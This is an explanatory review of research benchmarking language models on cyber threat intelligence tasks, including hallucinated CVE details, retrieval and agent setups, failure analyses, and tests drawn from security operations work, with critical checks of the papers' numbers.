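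Models also misread short texts in the version with the record. All seven accepted a statement that a flaw in PyMySQL, a database library, came from improper handling of JSON values, although the record refers to JSON keys. People also found this task difficult. Seven doctoral students and seven security professionals averaged 68% on a sample of the statements, below every model except Mistral 7B.

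Bhusal and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to give a probability as a measure of confidence in each answer to multiple-choice questions about CWE. Accuracy fell as confidence fell, especially at the lowest levels, so the probabilities gave some indication of which answers were wrong. GPT-4's probabilities were generally higher than Llama's, so a threshold chosen for one model would not suit the other.

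All these scores are for 2024 models. Berriche and colleagues reran three of SECURE's six tasks on ten newer models but left out the statements without records, so the table doesn't show how often a 2026 model would decline to answer.

### Identifiers that do not exist

Asking about a vulnerability that doesn't exist is a stricter test, since any description of it is a fabrication. Between April and June 2024, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE identifiers and 100 fake ones generated by a script, and asked for the product, severity, CWE type and description of each (*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, 2025).

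ChatGPT wrote a plausible advisory for 97 of the fake identifiers and 96 of the real ones, but for 95 of the real identifiers, the description had nothing to do with the actual vulnerability. When the researchers asked whether each fake identifier was real, ChatGPT flagged none of them as fake. An analyst therefore could not have told a real vulnerability from an invented one by the quality of the writing or by asking a follow-up question.

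The prompt made the problem worse by requiring an entry in every field and forbidding any other text, which left little room for answers like "I don't know". One person judged all the answers, and ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then.

In the same study, ChatGPT returned the right identifier 94% of the time when given the text of a real advisory. This is puzzling because producing an identifier from a description should be harder than the reverse, yet ChatGPT could describe almost none of the vulnerabilities from their identifiers. The advisory text may have included the identifier, or ChatGPT may have searched the web, and the paper rules out neither explanation.

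Fabrication seems to be much rarer when the prompt supplies the facts. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) examined intrusion detection rules that models wrote and found that the number of hallucinated rules, including those citing an unrelated CVE, was negligible when the prompt described a CVE. This matches Qian's figure of 1.2% for full reports.

Newer models still invent details in related areas, such as software packages. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports that 16 of 17 models went along with a request for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, an example and a security tip. If an attacker registers a package under that name, anyone who runs the command installs the attacker's code. This can cause an intrusion, which is more serious than the time an analyst wastes on a fake CVE. The figure comes from a single illustrative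 prompt, so it doesn't measure how often models invent packages.

### Judging an abstention

A model can decline to answer a question and still make a false claim in the same response. For *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, researchers read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found that 11 (17%) also contained a false claim about something related. A model might correctly decline to describe a CVE it doesn't recognise but then describe a neighbouring one wrongly, and a test that only checks for "I don't know" would miss the error.

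Abstention also leaves more work for the analyst. *X-LocVul* (2026), a study of vulnerability detection in code, recommends plotting risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets six wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 10%. Raising the confidence threshold might cut the risk to 5% but leave the analyst with 40 answers instead of 60. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to check the unanswered questions by hand.

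*X-LocVul* also found that a threshold chosen on data from one period could become unusable later, even though the model still ranked cases better than chance. Qian saw something similar on a set of newer reports, where agreement between answers still ranked them usefully but the old thresholds no longer worked. A team that relies on a threshold would have to keep checking it against recent cases with known answers.

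## Giving models sources to consult, and the errors that remain

A model with a search tool can look up answers it doesn't know. In 2025, Alam and colleagues repeated three AthenaBench tasks with a version of GPT-5 that could search the web.

| AthenaBench task | GPT-5 from memory | GPT-5 with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 39.0% | 63.0% |
| Countermeasures, F1 × 100 | 32.6 | 51.9 |
| Technique | 76.0% | 79.6% |

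The gain on techniques is only 18 more right answers out of 500, or 3.6 points. If the two runs are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 5 points, so chance could explain it. The other two gains are too large for chance to explain.

Alam and colleagues left out the tasks on weakness types and severity. The CVE descriptions in those questions come from NVD, and a search for the text could lead to an entry that also contains the answer.

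### Skill or answer key

The three remaining tasks have a milder form of the same problem. ATT&CK's public pages contain the answers to the questions about techniques and countermeasures, and the attribution questions come from public reports that name the attacker. Alam and colleagues reworded the source texts to make them harder to find. But their published attribution example contains the names of APT41's malware and several of the attackers' web addresses, such as word.msapp.workers.dev. Searching for any of these addresses could bring up the original report.

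For questions about countermeasures, a model with web search can find the source of the answer key. In the scenario with the remote-control device, GPT-5 wrongly recommended network segmentation when it answered from memory. The version with web search cited ATT&CK's page on the technique and gave the right answer.

Whether looking up the answer counts as skill depends on what the analyst needs. An analyst who asks which countermeasure ATT&CK recommends needs the model to find the right page, which requires recognising the technique from a description that doesn't name it. Finding an existing report is also a good way to attribute an attack that somebody has already investigated. But early in a new intrusion there is no such report, and the model has to weigh the evidence itself, so GPT-5 would probably score below 63% on new attacks. A stricter test would block the original reports and all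 copies of them, or use incidents that nobody has written about publicly.

GPT-5 scored only 51.9 even with the answers available online. It recognised the technique in 76% of scenarios from memory, and each technique's page lists its countermeasures, so it should have been able to score much higher. It may not have opened the right page, or may have returned too few of the countermeasures listed there.

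### How retrieval works

Many organisations give a model a fixed collection of documents instead of the open web. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) describes a typical version of plain retrieval:

1. Software splits the documents into chunks of 600 words. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 80 words, so that a sentence at the boundary keeps some of its context.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
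3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software looks for the chunks with the most similar vectors.
4. The software adds the eight best chunks to the prompt, and the language model writes its answer.

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

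This works well when a single short passage contains the answer, but badly when the answer depends on several passages. For example, an analyst might ask which of the servers controlling a piece of malware shares infrastructure with the attackers' phishing emails. The answer may be split between two chunks, with neither half resembling the question.

Differences in wording also make retrieval harder. ATT&CK has a technique called "LSASS Memory", named after the Windows process that handles logins. A threat report might say only that the attacker "harvested credentials from memory". A specialist would see the connection, but the two phrases may have quite different vectors.

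### Nine tasks that need several sources

*CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure such problems. It draws on CVE, CWE, ATT&CK, CAPEC (MITRE's catalogue of common attack patterns) and 321 threat reports. Its 1,860 questions fall into three groups.

| Group | Tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linking catalogue entries | CVE to CWE, CWE to CVE, CWE to CAPEC, CAPEC to ATT&CK | 1,139 |
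| Labelling passages from reports | Find the ATT&CK techniques or the CWE types | 380 |
| Combining reports | Describe a threat actor, a malware family's history or a campaign | 341 |

For the first group, the answer key is the set of official links between the catalogues. Experts produced the answers for the other two.

Cheng and colleagues compared each question's similarity to the right evidence with its similarity to the top search result. The average difference was 0.06 for linking entries, 0.31 for labelling passages and 0.43 for combining reports. The right evidence had an average rank of 4.2, 6.5 and 9.2 respectively, while a typical system gives the model only the first five results. Combining reports was hardest partly because of aliases, since a search for APT29 can miss a report that uses the group's other name, Cozy Bear. Advertisements and menus copied from web pages also made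 the chunks of text harder to match.

The researchers designed a different remedy for each group:

- **Linking entries:** the model first rewrites the description in the vocabulary of the target catalogue, then searches for that.
- **Labelling passages:** the model splits the passage into single actions and searches for each one separately.
- **Combining reports:** software replaces aliases with one standard name, then ranks reports by the names they share with the question. Rare names count for more.

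One of their examples concerns Magniber, a family of ransomware. It starts with a 2023 report about attackers bypassing SmartScreen, a Windows feature that warns about suspicious files. The third method found a 2017 report on Magniber attacks in South Korea and a 2021 report on its use of PrintNightmare, a flaw in Windows printing. Plain retrieval missed both, so an analyst relying on it would not have seen that the activity went back six years.

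### Scores with and without sources

The test covered ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3 8B, on 691 of the questions. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | From memory | Plain retrieval | Security-specific retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE to CWE | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| CWE to CVE | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| CAPEC to ATT&CK | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
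| CWE to CAPEC | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Techniques in a passage | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Weakness types in a passage | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Campaign | not tested | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Threat actor | not tested | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Malware history | not tested | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The first six rows are F1 scores. For the last three, GPT-4 judged each claim in each answer. On a sample of 115 claims, its judgments agreed closely with those of three experts (a kappa of 0.85).

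Cheng and colleagues report that security-specific retrieval improved on plain retrieval by up to 35.2 percentage points for linking entries (Claude 3.5 Haiku), 16.0 for labelling passages (GPT-5) and 11.3 for combining reports (Llama 3 405B). The average gains were about 31, 4 and 7.5 points, respectively. In labelling passages with weakness types, five of the ten models did worse with the security-specific method than with plain retrieval.

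The very low scores from memory probably understate what models can do without sources. GPT-5 scored 0.15 on matching CVE descriptions to CWE types, but 71.6% on the same kind of task in AthenaBench. It scored 0.03 when asked for a CVE that illustrates a weakness, although it can surely name some well-known ones. The answer key may accept only the particular CVE behind each question, which would make most correct examples count as wrong. The test probably exaggerates the benefit of having any sources at all.

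Some of the scores for plain retrieval are uncertain too. As a check, Cheng and colleagues split the questions into older and newer halves. Plain retrieval then scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the two tasks that link CVEs and CWEs, but no model had scored above 0.75 on either task in the main test. The check's scores on the other four tasks are close to GPT-4o's in the main test. If the check is right, the security-specific method had almost no room for improvement on two of the four linking tasks.

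### Finding the evidence and using it

A model can fail because the search missed the right evidence or because the model misused the evidence it was given. Cheng and colleagues report how often the search found the right evidence for GPT-4o and how good the model's answers were.

| Group | Evidence found, plain | Score, plain | Evidence found, security-specific | Score, security-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
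| Linking entries | 84.5% | 0.68 | 98.5% | 0.98 |
| Labelling passages | 79.0% | 0.61 | 89.0% | 0.66 |
| Combining reports | 73.3% | 0.53 | 76.3% | 0.57 |

When linking entries, GPT-4o was often given the right entry but chose a similar one, such as out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) instead of out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). Better search nearly eliminated both these errors and the cases where evidence was missing. For passages, the security-specific search found the right evidence 89% of the time, but the score was only 0.66, so much of the remaining error must come from how the model used the evidence. For reports, errors come from both the search and the model's use of evidence, since the search still missed about a quarter of the evidence.

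Retrieved text can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. When identifying techniques in passages, GPT-5 scored 0.83 from memory but only 0.74 with plain retrieval, and four other models also did worse with retrieval. Cheng and colleagues explain that each irrelevant catalogue entry in the prompt can end up in the answer. The CSEBenchmark experiment could not have detected this kind of harm.

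The researchers also examined 100 selected cases. With the right evidence, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89%, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 scored 61%. With the wrong evidence, GPT-5 scored 42% and Llama 3 8B 18%. If the search finds the right evidence in a share h of cases, a model's expected score is

score = h × score with right evidence + (1 − h) × score with wrong evidence

At h = 0.8, this gives about 80% for GPT-5 and 52% for Llama 3 8B. Raising h to 0.9 adds 4 to 5 points for each model, so better search alone would not close the gap between them. These figures are rough because the cases were selected and the scores with the right evidence are for pairs of models.

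Cheng and colleagues tested two general ways to improve search with GPT-4o. In the first, another model re-sorted the top 50 results. In the second, GPT-4o could refine its search over up to three rounds. For linking entries, the three-round method raised the score from 0.68 to 0.73, compared with 0.98 for security-specific retrieval. For labelling passages and combining reports, it closed about half of the gap between plain and security-specific retrieval, though that gap was small to begin with. The paper concludes that such methods close only a small fraction of the gap, which fits the result for linking entries but not those for the other two tasks.

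### Models that search in several steps

With plain retrieval, the software searches once and the model answers. An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result before choosing the next. It can look up a name, open a record and follow a reference to another catalogue.

*CTIFoundry* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of each agent on the CTIConnect questions. One version had the sources as ordinary files and could search them with standard text commands. The other had the same material as linked records, along with seven specialised tools and written advice on how to investigate. The tools include one that finds all the names of a threat actor and one that follows official links between catalogues. Both versions used the same models and had at most 20 steps per question.

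The linked records raised GPT-5.4's average score from 0.610 to 0.829 and that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, from 0.470 to 0.745. The smaller model with linked records therefore beat the larger one with ordinary files. GPT-5.4's gains varied widely by task:

| Task | Ordinary files | Linked records, tools and advice |
|---|---|---|
| CVE to CWE | 0.588 | 1.000 |
| CAPEC to ATT&CK | 0.317 | 1.000 |
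| CWE to CAPEC | 0.425 | 0.950 |
| CWE to CVE | 0.660 | 0.723 |
| Techniques in a passage | 0.523 | 0.631 |
| Weakness types in a passage | 0.497 | 0.625 |
| Campaign | 0.845 | 0.874 |
| Threat actor | 0.830 | 0.852 |
| Malware history | 0.804 | 0.802 |

The first three tasks account for 82% of the total gain. In these tasks, the answer key is made up of the same official links that the agent can follow, so once it has identified the record behind the question, it only has to follow the link. The ordinary files contain those links too, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and following an official link is good practice. But it can't help when nobody has recorded a weakness type for a new vulnerability. Analysts are more likely to meet such cases now that NIST has stopped trying to complete every entry.

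The advice also fits the benchmark closely. For linking questions, the advice is that the question paraphrases one source entry, whose official link gives the answer. An analyst's own question may not paraphrase any existing record. When the researchers tested the two additions separately with GPT-5.4, the tools alone raised the average to 0.746 and the advice alone raised it to 0.672. For labelling passages, the advice alone did about as well as both together, so the linked records seem to have contributed little there.

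On one question, the agent with ordinary files found the right CVE record in its first search but gave the wrong weakness type. The agent with linked records found the same CVE and followed its link to the right answer. Each took four steps and about eight seconds, so extra searching does not explain the difference.

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 12.3 tool calls per question with ordinary files and 5.1 with linked records. In both setups, accuracy fell as the number of calls rose, probably because the agents kept searching when they were stuck. A security team could check an answer by hand when the search for it was unusually long.

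Cheng and colleagues also report that their system contains no fabricated identifiers, because software checks each one against the catalogues when it builds the records. The check covers the records but not the agent's answers, and an agent can still choose a real identifier that doesn't fit.

Scores from the two studies are hard to reconcile. In the first study, GPT-5 working from memory scored 0.83 on techniques in passages, but in the second, the newer GPT-5.4 scored only 0.631 with linked records. Misleading search results may explain part of the gap, as they did for GPT-5 with plain retrieval. The prompts or the marking may also differ, so comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between them.

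### Three causes of failure

Retrieval helps with missing facts, but sources can mislead a model, contradict one another or contain nothing about a new attack. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025, since revised), Meng, Tang and colleagues tried to measure how often each of these problems causes errors. They tested eight general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and seven specialised security models on 28 tasks, ranging from linking log entries to a CVE to writing response plans. The tasks included about 54,000 cases in total, some of which count towards several tasks.

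GPT-5 identified the threat actor in 89.2% of cases, compared with 39% in AthenaBench without web search. One likely reason is that the model could choose from a list of candidates.

The researchers sorted the failures into three groups:

- **Misleading associations.** A model treats things that appear together as connected. Microsoft's monthly security bulletins list many CVEs at once. When a threat report mentioned one of them, PrintNightmare, GPT-5 concluded that attackers had exploited all the others in the same campaign.
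- **Conflicting sources.** After attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, some advisories presented the patches as a complete fix. Others warned that attackers could still get in through programs they had left behind. A system using the model Qwen relied on the first group and gave false reassurance.
- **Poor transfer to new threats.** A model applies a familiar pattern to an unfamiliar attack. In 2023, criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, and reached many organisations through their suppliers. A model underestimated the damage because it expected an ordinary ransomware attack on a single victim.

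One case can belong to all three categories. In the MOVEit case, a model also blamed the group Silence because of a program associated with it, although later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p.

### How the researchers found and sorted failures

Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so Meng and colleagues measured how similar each answer was to a reference text. One of their measures was BLEU, which scores how many words and short phrases the two texts share. They ranked the answers by similarity and divided them into groups of 5%. People checked a few answers in each group and decided which ranges of scores indicated success or failure. Software then applied these ranges to the rest, and people checked the borderline cases. In total, people read less than 1.5% of the answers.

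Text similarity is a poor test of whether an answer about security is right. Suppose the reference answer is "The flaw lets an unauthenticated attacker read files." An answer with "authenticated" instead of "unauthenticated" shares seven of the eight words but has the opposite meaning. "Anyone can view files without logging in" is right but shares only the word "files". The human checks help set the ranges, but they can't separate right and wrong answers that have the same score. The procedure also stops when the mix of causes no longer changes, so it may never examine some groups.

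People first drew up a list of causes from a sample of failures, and a language model looked for failures that didn't fit the list. They repeated this until no new causes appeared, and ended with 15 narrower types within the three groups. Four models then labelled each failure, saw one another's labels and labelled it again. If the models disagreed or any of them changed its label, a person chose the label.

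According to the study, people had to decide fewer than 1.8% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. Working alone, GPT-5 assigned 18.3% of cases to the type for unfamiliar attack patterns, and Gemini assigned 26.8%. Unless the two models labelled different cases, they must have disagreed on at least 8.5% of them.

The method's final shares for each type were close to those from human labelling, at 22.33% and 22.29% for conflicting reports, for example. But similar shares don't show that the method labelled individual cases correctly, because it could have assigned as many failures to a cause as the human labellers did without choosing the same ones.

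### What the percentages mean

| Cause | General models | Security models |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading associations | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| Conflicting sources | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Poor transfer to new threats | 33.7% | 31.1% |

Meng and colleagues state that these are shares of the entire dataset, which would include cases the models answered correctly. They also note that one case can have several causes, so the shares can't be added to get an overall failure rate.

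The shares probably do not refer to all cases. For general models, the 15 narrower types add up to 156%. If half of all answers were wrong, each wrong answer would need about three causes on average to reach that total. If the shares refer only to wrong answers, the average is a more plausible 1.6 causes each.

Neither reading makes all the figures consistent. One type of misleading association occurs when a model mistakes background details, such as a victim's location, for evidence of a cause. For security models, this type's share is 17.7%, but the share for all misleading associations is only 11.6%, which is impossible if both are shares of the same cases.

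The study therefore gives good examples of how models fail, but only weak evidence of how often each cause occurs. Conflicting sources may be a more common cause than misleading associations, since the gap is fairly wide for both kinds of model. The small difference between conflicting sources and poor transfer in general models is not reliable.

### Testing the proposed defences

Meng and colleagues also tried to reduce the failures. In their first method, they change details that should not affect the answer, such as the report's date or the victim's industry, and ask the model again. If the answer changes too often, they flag the answer as unreliable. They can also combine the answers from all the versions in a weighted vote.

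Giving the models sources to consult improved every model on every task. GPT-5's F1 for detecting false flags, which are clues planted to blame somebody else, rose from 0.679 to 0.767. Its score for identifying threat actors rose less, from 89.2% to 91.3%.

The researchers take the gains on false flags as proof that misleading associations were the main problem there. But the method targets all three causes at once, so the gains can't be traced to any one of them. The researchers also compared the method with a single ordinary answer, and taking a vote across several answers to the unchanged question might have helped too. Some of the details they treat as irrelevant are real evidence. A group's usual targets can help identify it, so an answer that changes with the victim's industry isn't necessarily wrong.

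The second set of defences is specific to each type of failure. Some change the retrieval, for example by preferring recent sources, grouping reports that agree and replacing aliases with one name. Others add rules for reasoning, such as requiring a quotation that connects an attacker to the incident, or telling the model to abstain if the evidence is weak. The results for general models show which approach helps with which failure:

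| Type of failure | No defence | Retrieval changes | Reasoning rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old evidence contradicts new | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Reports disagree about the attack | 25.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Background details taken for causes | 13.6% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Unfamiliar attack patterns | 22.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |

Better retrieval helped most when the sources were old or contradictory, and reasoning rules helped most when the model drew the wrong conclusion from its sources. This pattern is plausible and useful in deciding what to fix first. The size of the improvements is less certain, because the researchers designed the defences around the failures they had found. Some rules also encourage the model not to answer, which can reduce the number of wrong answers without producing more right ones, and the results don't separate these two effects.

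Unfamiliar attacks remained a problem, especially for the security models. Changing the retrieval reduced their share of these failures only from 28.3% to 24.1%, and both kinds of defence together reduced it to 11.3%. When an attack is new, there may be no report to retrieve, and existing reports may describe something else.

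## Tests built from analysts' actual work

Most of the tests so far give the model a ready-made question. Analysts who write threat intelligence must first decide which news is worth their time, then search for more material and write a report that other people can act on. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on all three stages. Its material comes from the daily work of a large technology company's threat intelligence division, and most of the researchers work at Microsoft.

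### From news article to finished report

In the first stage, the model reads 488 articles, decides whether each is worth analysing, and gives those it accepts a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In the second stage, it starts from 55 web pages about incidents and looks for more pages about the same incidents.

In the last stage, drafting, the model extracts indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as file fingerprints, IP addresses and domain names, and labels the attacker's behaviour with ATT&CK techniques. The answer key has 1,310 indicators and 1,565 technique labels. For 412 articles, the model also writes about the attacker and the root cause of the incident.

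Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, along with versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that they fine-tuned on the company's security data. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting articles from summaries | Precision | 35.9% | 39.8% | 33.9% | 34.8% |
| | Recall | 99.0% | 90.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
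| Priority, from summaries | Exact matches | 56.6% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Further search | Useful pages per incident | 3.54 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Indicators | Precision | 82.4% | 85.0% | 88.5% | 69.4% |
| Techniques | Precision | 27.9% | 34.8% | 23.9% | 17.7% |
| | Recall | 22.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| Text about the attacker | Accuracy, 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Text about the cause | Accuracy, 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

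The rates for selecting articles imply that the analysts had accepted 99 of the 488. GPT-4o accepted 273, including 98 of those 99. It is a useful first filter because it discarded 215 articles and lost only one that the analysts wanted, although somebody would still have to remove 175 irrelevant articles. High recall alone would not show that it is useful, since a program that accepted every article would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%.

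The models were no more selective when given full articles instead of summaries. With the full articles, GPT-4o accepted 326 and missed no relevant ones. Nearly every security article mentions some threat and some target, which may be why the models accepted so many.

Technique labelling was much weaker. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.25, while the two human annotators in *AnnoCTR* reached 0.54 on other reports. Ambiguous labels therefore probably explain only part of the problem. One model labelled T1556.004 "Bypass User Account Control", although that identifier stands for tampering with the login process on network devices. A model made a similar mistake with indicators, reporting the ID of a source code change as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Both are long strings of letters and digits, so only the context distinguishes them.

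The models wrote better about the causes of attacks than about the attackers. An article about an attack usually explains how it worked, but a profile of the group behind it needs history from other sources. One model wrote little about WIRTE, an espionage group, beyond saying that it had links to Hamas and a group called the Gaza Cybergang. The experts also wanted to know how long WIRTE had been active, whom it attacks and how it gets into their systems.

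GPT-4o's large apparent improvement on these profiles after fine-tuning is doubtful. The fine-tuned model and o3-mini scored within 0.001 of each other on all six criteria for the text about attackers, so one set of scores may be a copy of the other.

### What expert feedback and databases added

The company's analysts use a system called the Threat Research Agent. It searches for related articles, drafts a report with sources, and checks details against outside databases such as VirusTotal, which holds scan results for suspicious files. Experts correct the drafts, and their corrections go into later prompts.

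| Measure | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the system | o3-mini alone | o3-mini in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators, precision | 82.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| Techniques, precision | 27.9% | 30.7% | 34.8% | 41.9% |
| Techniques, recall | 22.7% | 21.6% | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Text about the attacker, accuracy | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Text about the cause, accuracy | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

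The paper's text gives the gain in precision for indicators as 26 percentage points, but its detailed results show gains of 1.9 to 5.3 points. GPT-4o gained 2.6 points, so the 26 may come from a misplaced decimal point.

Checking against a database can confirm only what the database contains. VirusTotal, for example, had an entry for only one of the four file fingerprints in the system's published report on an attack against Ivanti's remote-access products. Such a database is most likely to lack entries for new attacks, which matter most to analysts.

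The gain on techniques came partly from giving fewer labels. If the rates pool all the articles, o3-mini returned about 790 labels on its own, of which 275 were right, and about 580 within the system, of which 244 were right. An analyst using the system would have fewer wrong labels to remove but more missing ones to add.

GPT-4o's text about attackers improved most, but it also had the most room for improvement. The system adds searches, databases and experts' feedback together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them produced the improvement. One analyst reported learning from a draft that many MikroTik routers came with a built-in administrator account and a blank password, a fact the analyst had missed after reading several articles.

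### Malware logs and threat reports

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) kept the multiple-choice format but based the questions on material from a security operations centre. Most of the researchers work at Meta or the security company CrowdStrike. For 609 questions on malware, they ran malicious programs in a sandbox and gave the model the resulting log, which lists processes, network connections and files. Another 588 questions are about 45 threat reports. Meta's Llama models drafted most of the questions, and security experts checked and edited all of them.

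Several options can be right, and a model gets the point only if it selects all the right ones and no others. The study also reports a more lenient measure, the Jaccard score:

Jaccard score = right options selected ÷ options that are selected, right or both

If the correct answers are A, C and D and the model selects only A and C, it gets no point for accuracy but a Jaccard score of 2/3.

Models available in the first half of 2025 answered 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the report questions correctly. Random guessing would score 0.6–4.3% on malware and 1.7–2.9% on reports, depending on how the guesser chose the number of options to select. Early coverage, such as a Cyber Security News article, gives 15–28% for malware, but those scores came from a bug. A Microsoft team found the bug, and Deason and colleagues corrected the scores in October 2025.

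The strict scoring makes these numbers look worse than the models' judgement of single options. Suppose a model judges each option separately and is right with probability q. It then answers a question with m options correctly with probability

qᵐ

With nine options, the paper's assumed number for malware questions, a score of 34% corresponds to a q of 0.89. With six options, a score of 53% corresponds to a q of 0.90. Much of the gap between the malware and report scores could therefore come from the number of options, although this calculation treats judgements about options in the same question as independent, which they hardly are in practice. A q of 0.89 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected every option would judge about 74% of them correctly.

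Models did 5 to 10 points better when they received the reports as text rather than as page images. But one question depended on a screenshot of malicious QR codes. All six models tested answered it correctly from the images, while only o3 did so from the text. Three got it wrong when they received both, so adding the text seems to have interfered with their use of the picture.

Deason and colleagues also shortened the malware logs to the most important fields, which hardly changed the scores. They take this as a sign that models can find the relevant signals in a long log. Another possibility is that some questions don't need the log. In the paper's simplified example, one question is which Windows function most strongly indicates process injection, a way of running code inside another program. A model could answer that from general knowledge. Repeating the test without the logs would show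 how common such questions are.

The study stopped before GPT-5 and Claude 4, so its scores don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

### Investigating an incident step by step

In Wu, Velazco and colleagues' *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), the model has to find the evidence itself. The researchers simulated eight attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses for demonstrations, and collected the logs in a database of 57 tables. Each of the test's 589 questions describes an alert and asks for a fact connected with another alert, such as a user account's identifier. The model isn't told how the tables are organised. It has up to 25 steps to write queries in the database language SQL, read the results and reach an answer.

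To write the questions, the researchers drew a network that links each alert to the accounts, machines and addresses in it. A language model then turned pairs of alerts into questions, each with a path through the network as its solution. A correct answer scores 1, and the path allows partial credit for wrong ones. A wrong answer gets 0.4 for including the finding just before the correct one on the path and 0.16 for including the finding before that, so an answer with both scores 0.56.

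| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.582 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.085 |

Claude Opus 4.5's score of 60.6% includes partial credit, so it answered at most that share of the questions correctly. The newest models in the published results, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, date from late 2025, so the best current models may well score higher.

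Reasoning made a large difference to GPT-5's score, which SC Media reports as 56.2% at the high reasoning setting and 37.5% at the low one. By contrast, Deason and colleagues found no large advantage for reasoning models on CyberSOCEval. One plausible explanation is that an investigation requires the model to plan and recover from failed searches, while CyberSOCEval gives it all the material at once.

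The benchmark measures database skills as well as security knowledge. Across models, the correlation between the share of queries that worked and the reward was 0.86. Better models probably do better at both, so the correlation doesn't prove that failed queries caused the low scores, but the benchmark can't measure a model's knowledge of attacks if the model can't navigate the tables.

Existing alerts helped too. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with different parts of the database:

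| Logs available to GPT-4o | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Alerts only | 0.459 |
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 |

Giving a model only the raw logs resembles investigating an attack that no security product has noticed, where an analyst has no alerts to work from. The questions come from the alert tables, so a model given only those tables gets the answers with most of the irrelevant material already removed.

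GPT-4o's reward rose to 0.563 when the model had three solved examples and up to three attempts. But the experiment used the answer key to decide whether the model needed another attempt, and a real investigation has no answer key to show that the first answer was wrong.

### Rating threats and advising the police

An incident's urgency depends on more than the severity of one vulnerability. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2026) uses incident records from MISP, a platform through which organisations share threat data. Experts at those organisations had rated each incident as high, medium or low. The study became freely available in September 2026, but it is a 2025 workshop paper and covers only open models from 2025 or earlier.

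The test has 486 incidents, of which 332 are rated low. A program that always answered "low" would therefore be right 68.3% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.271. Without extra training, the best model, Command-R+, had a macro-F1 of 0.313 but an accuracy of 31.7%. Most models did worse than this program on both measures, largely because they rated low-rated incidents as medium or high.

Fine-tuning on 111 incidents of each level raised the best macro-F1 to 0.574, achieved by Llama 3.3 70B. Its accuracy was 70.4%, only ten more correct answers than always choosing "low" would give. The gain is still useful, because always choosing "low" misses every serious incident. Some of the remaining error may come from the ratings, since organisations can differ on what "high" means.

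The models' tendency to exaggerate matches the results for CVSS scores in CTIBench, but CyberThreat-Eval suggests the opposite. The average error in its models' priority numbers was +0.45 to +0.68, and a higher number means lower urgency. If the error is the model's number minus the analysts', the models treated incidents as less urgent than the analysts did. Correcting for exaggeration on one task could therefore make answers on another less accurate.

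Police officers are often the first to arrive after a cyberattack and may know little about computers. In *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, Sleeba C and Nath (2026) mostly survey tools that could help these officers, but they also asked DeepSeek, in five different wordings, whether to turn off a computer that may have ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment. They advise against turning it off immediately, because its memory may hold evidence and encryption keys that disappear when the power goes off. DeepSeek gave the wrong advice three times.

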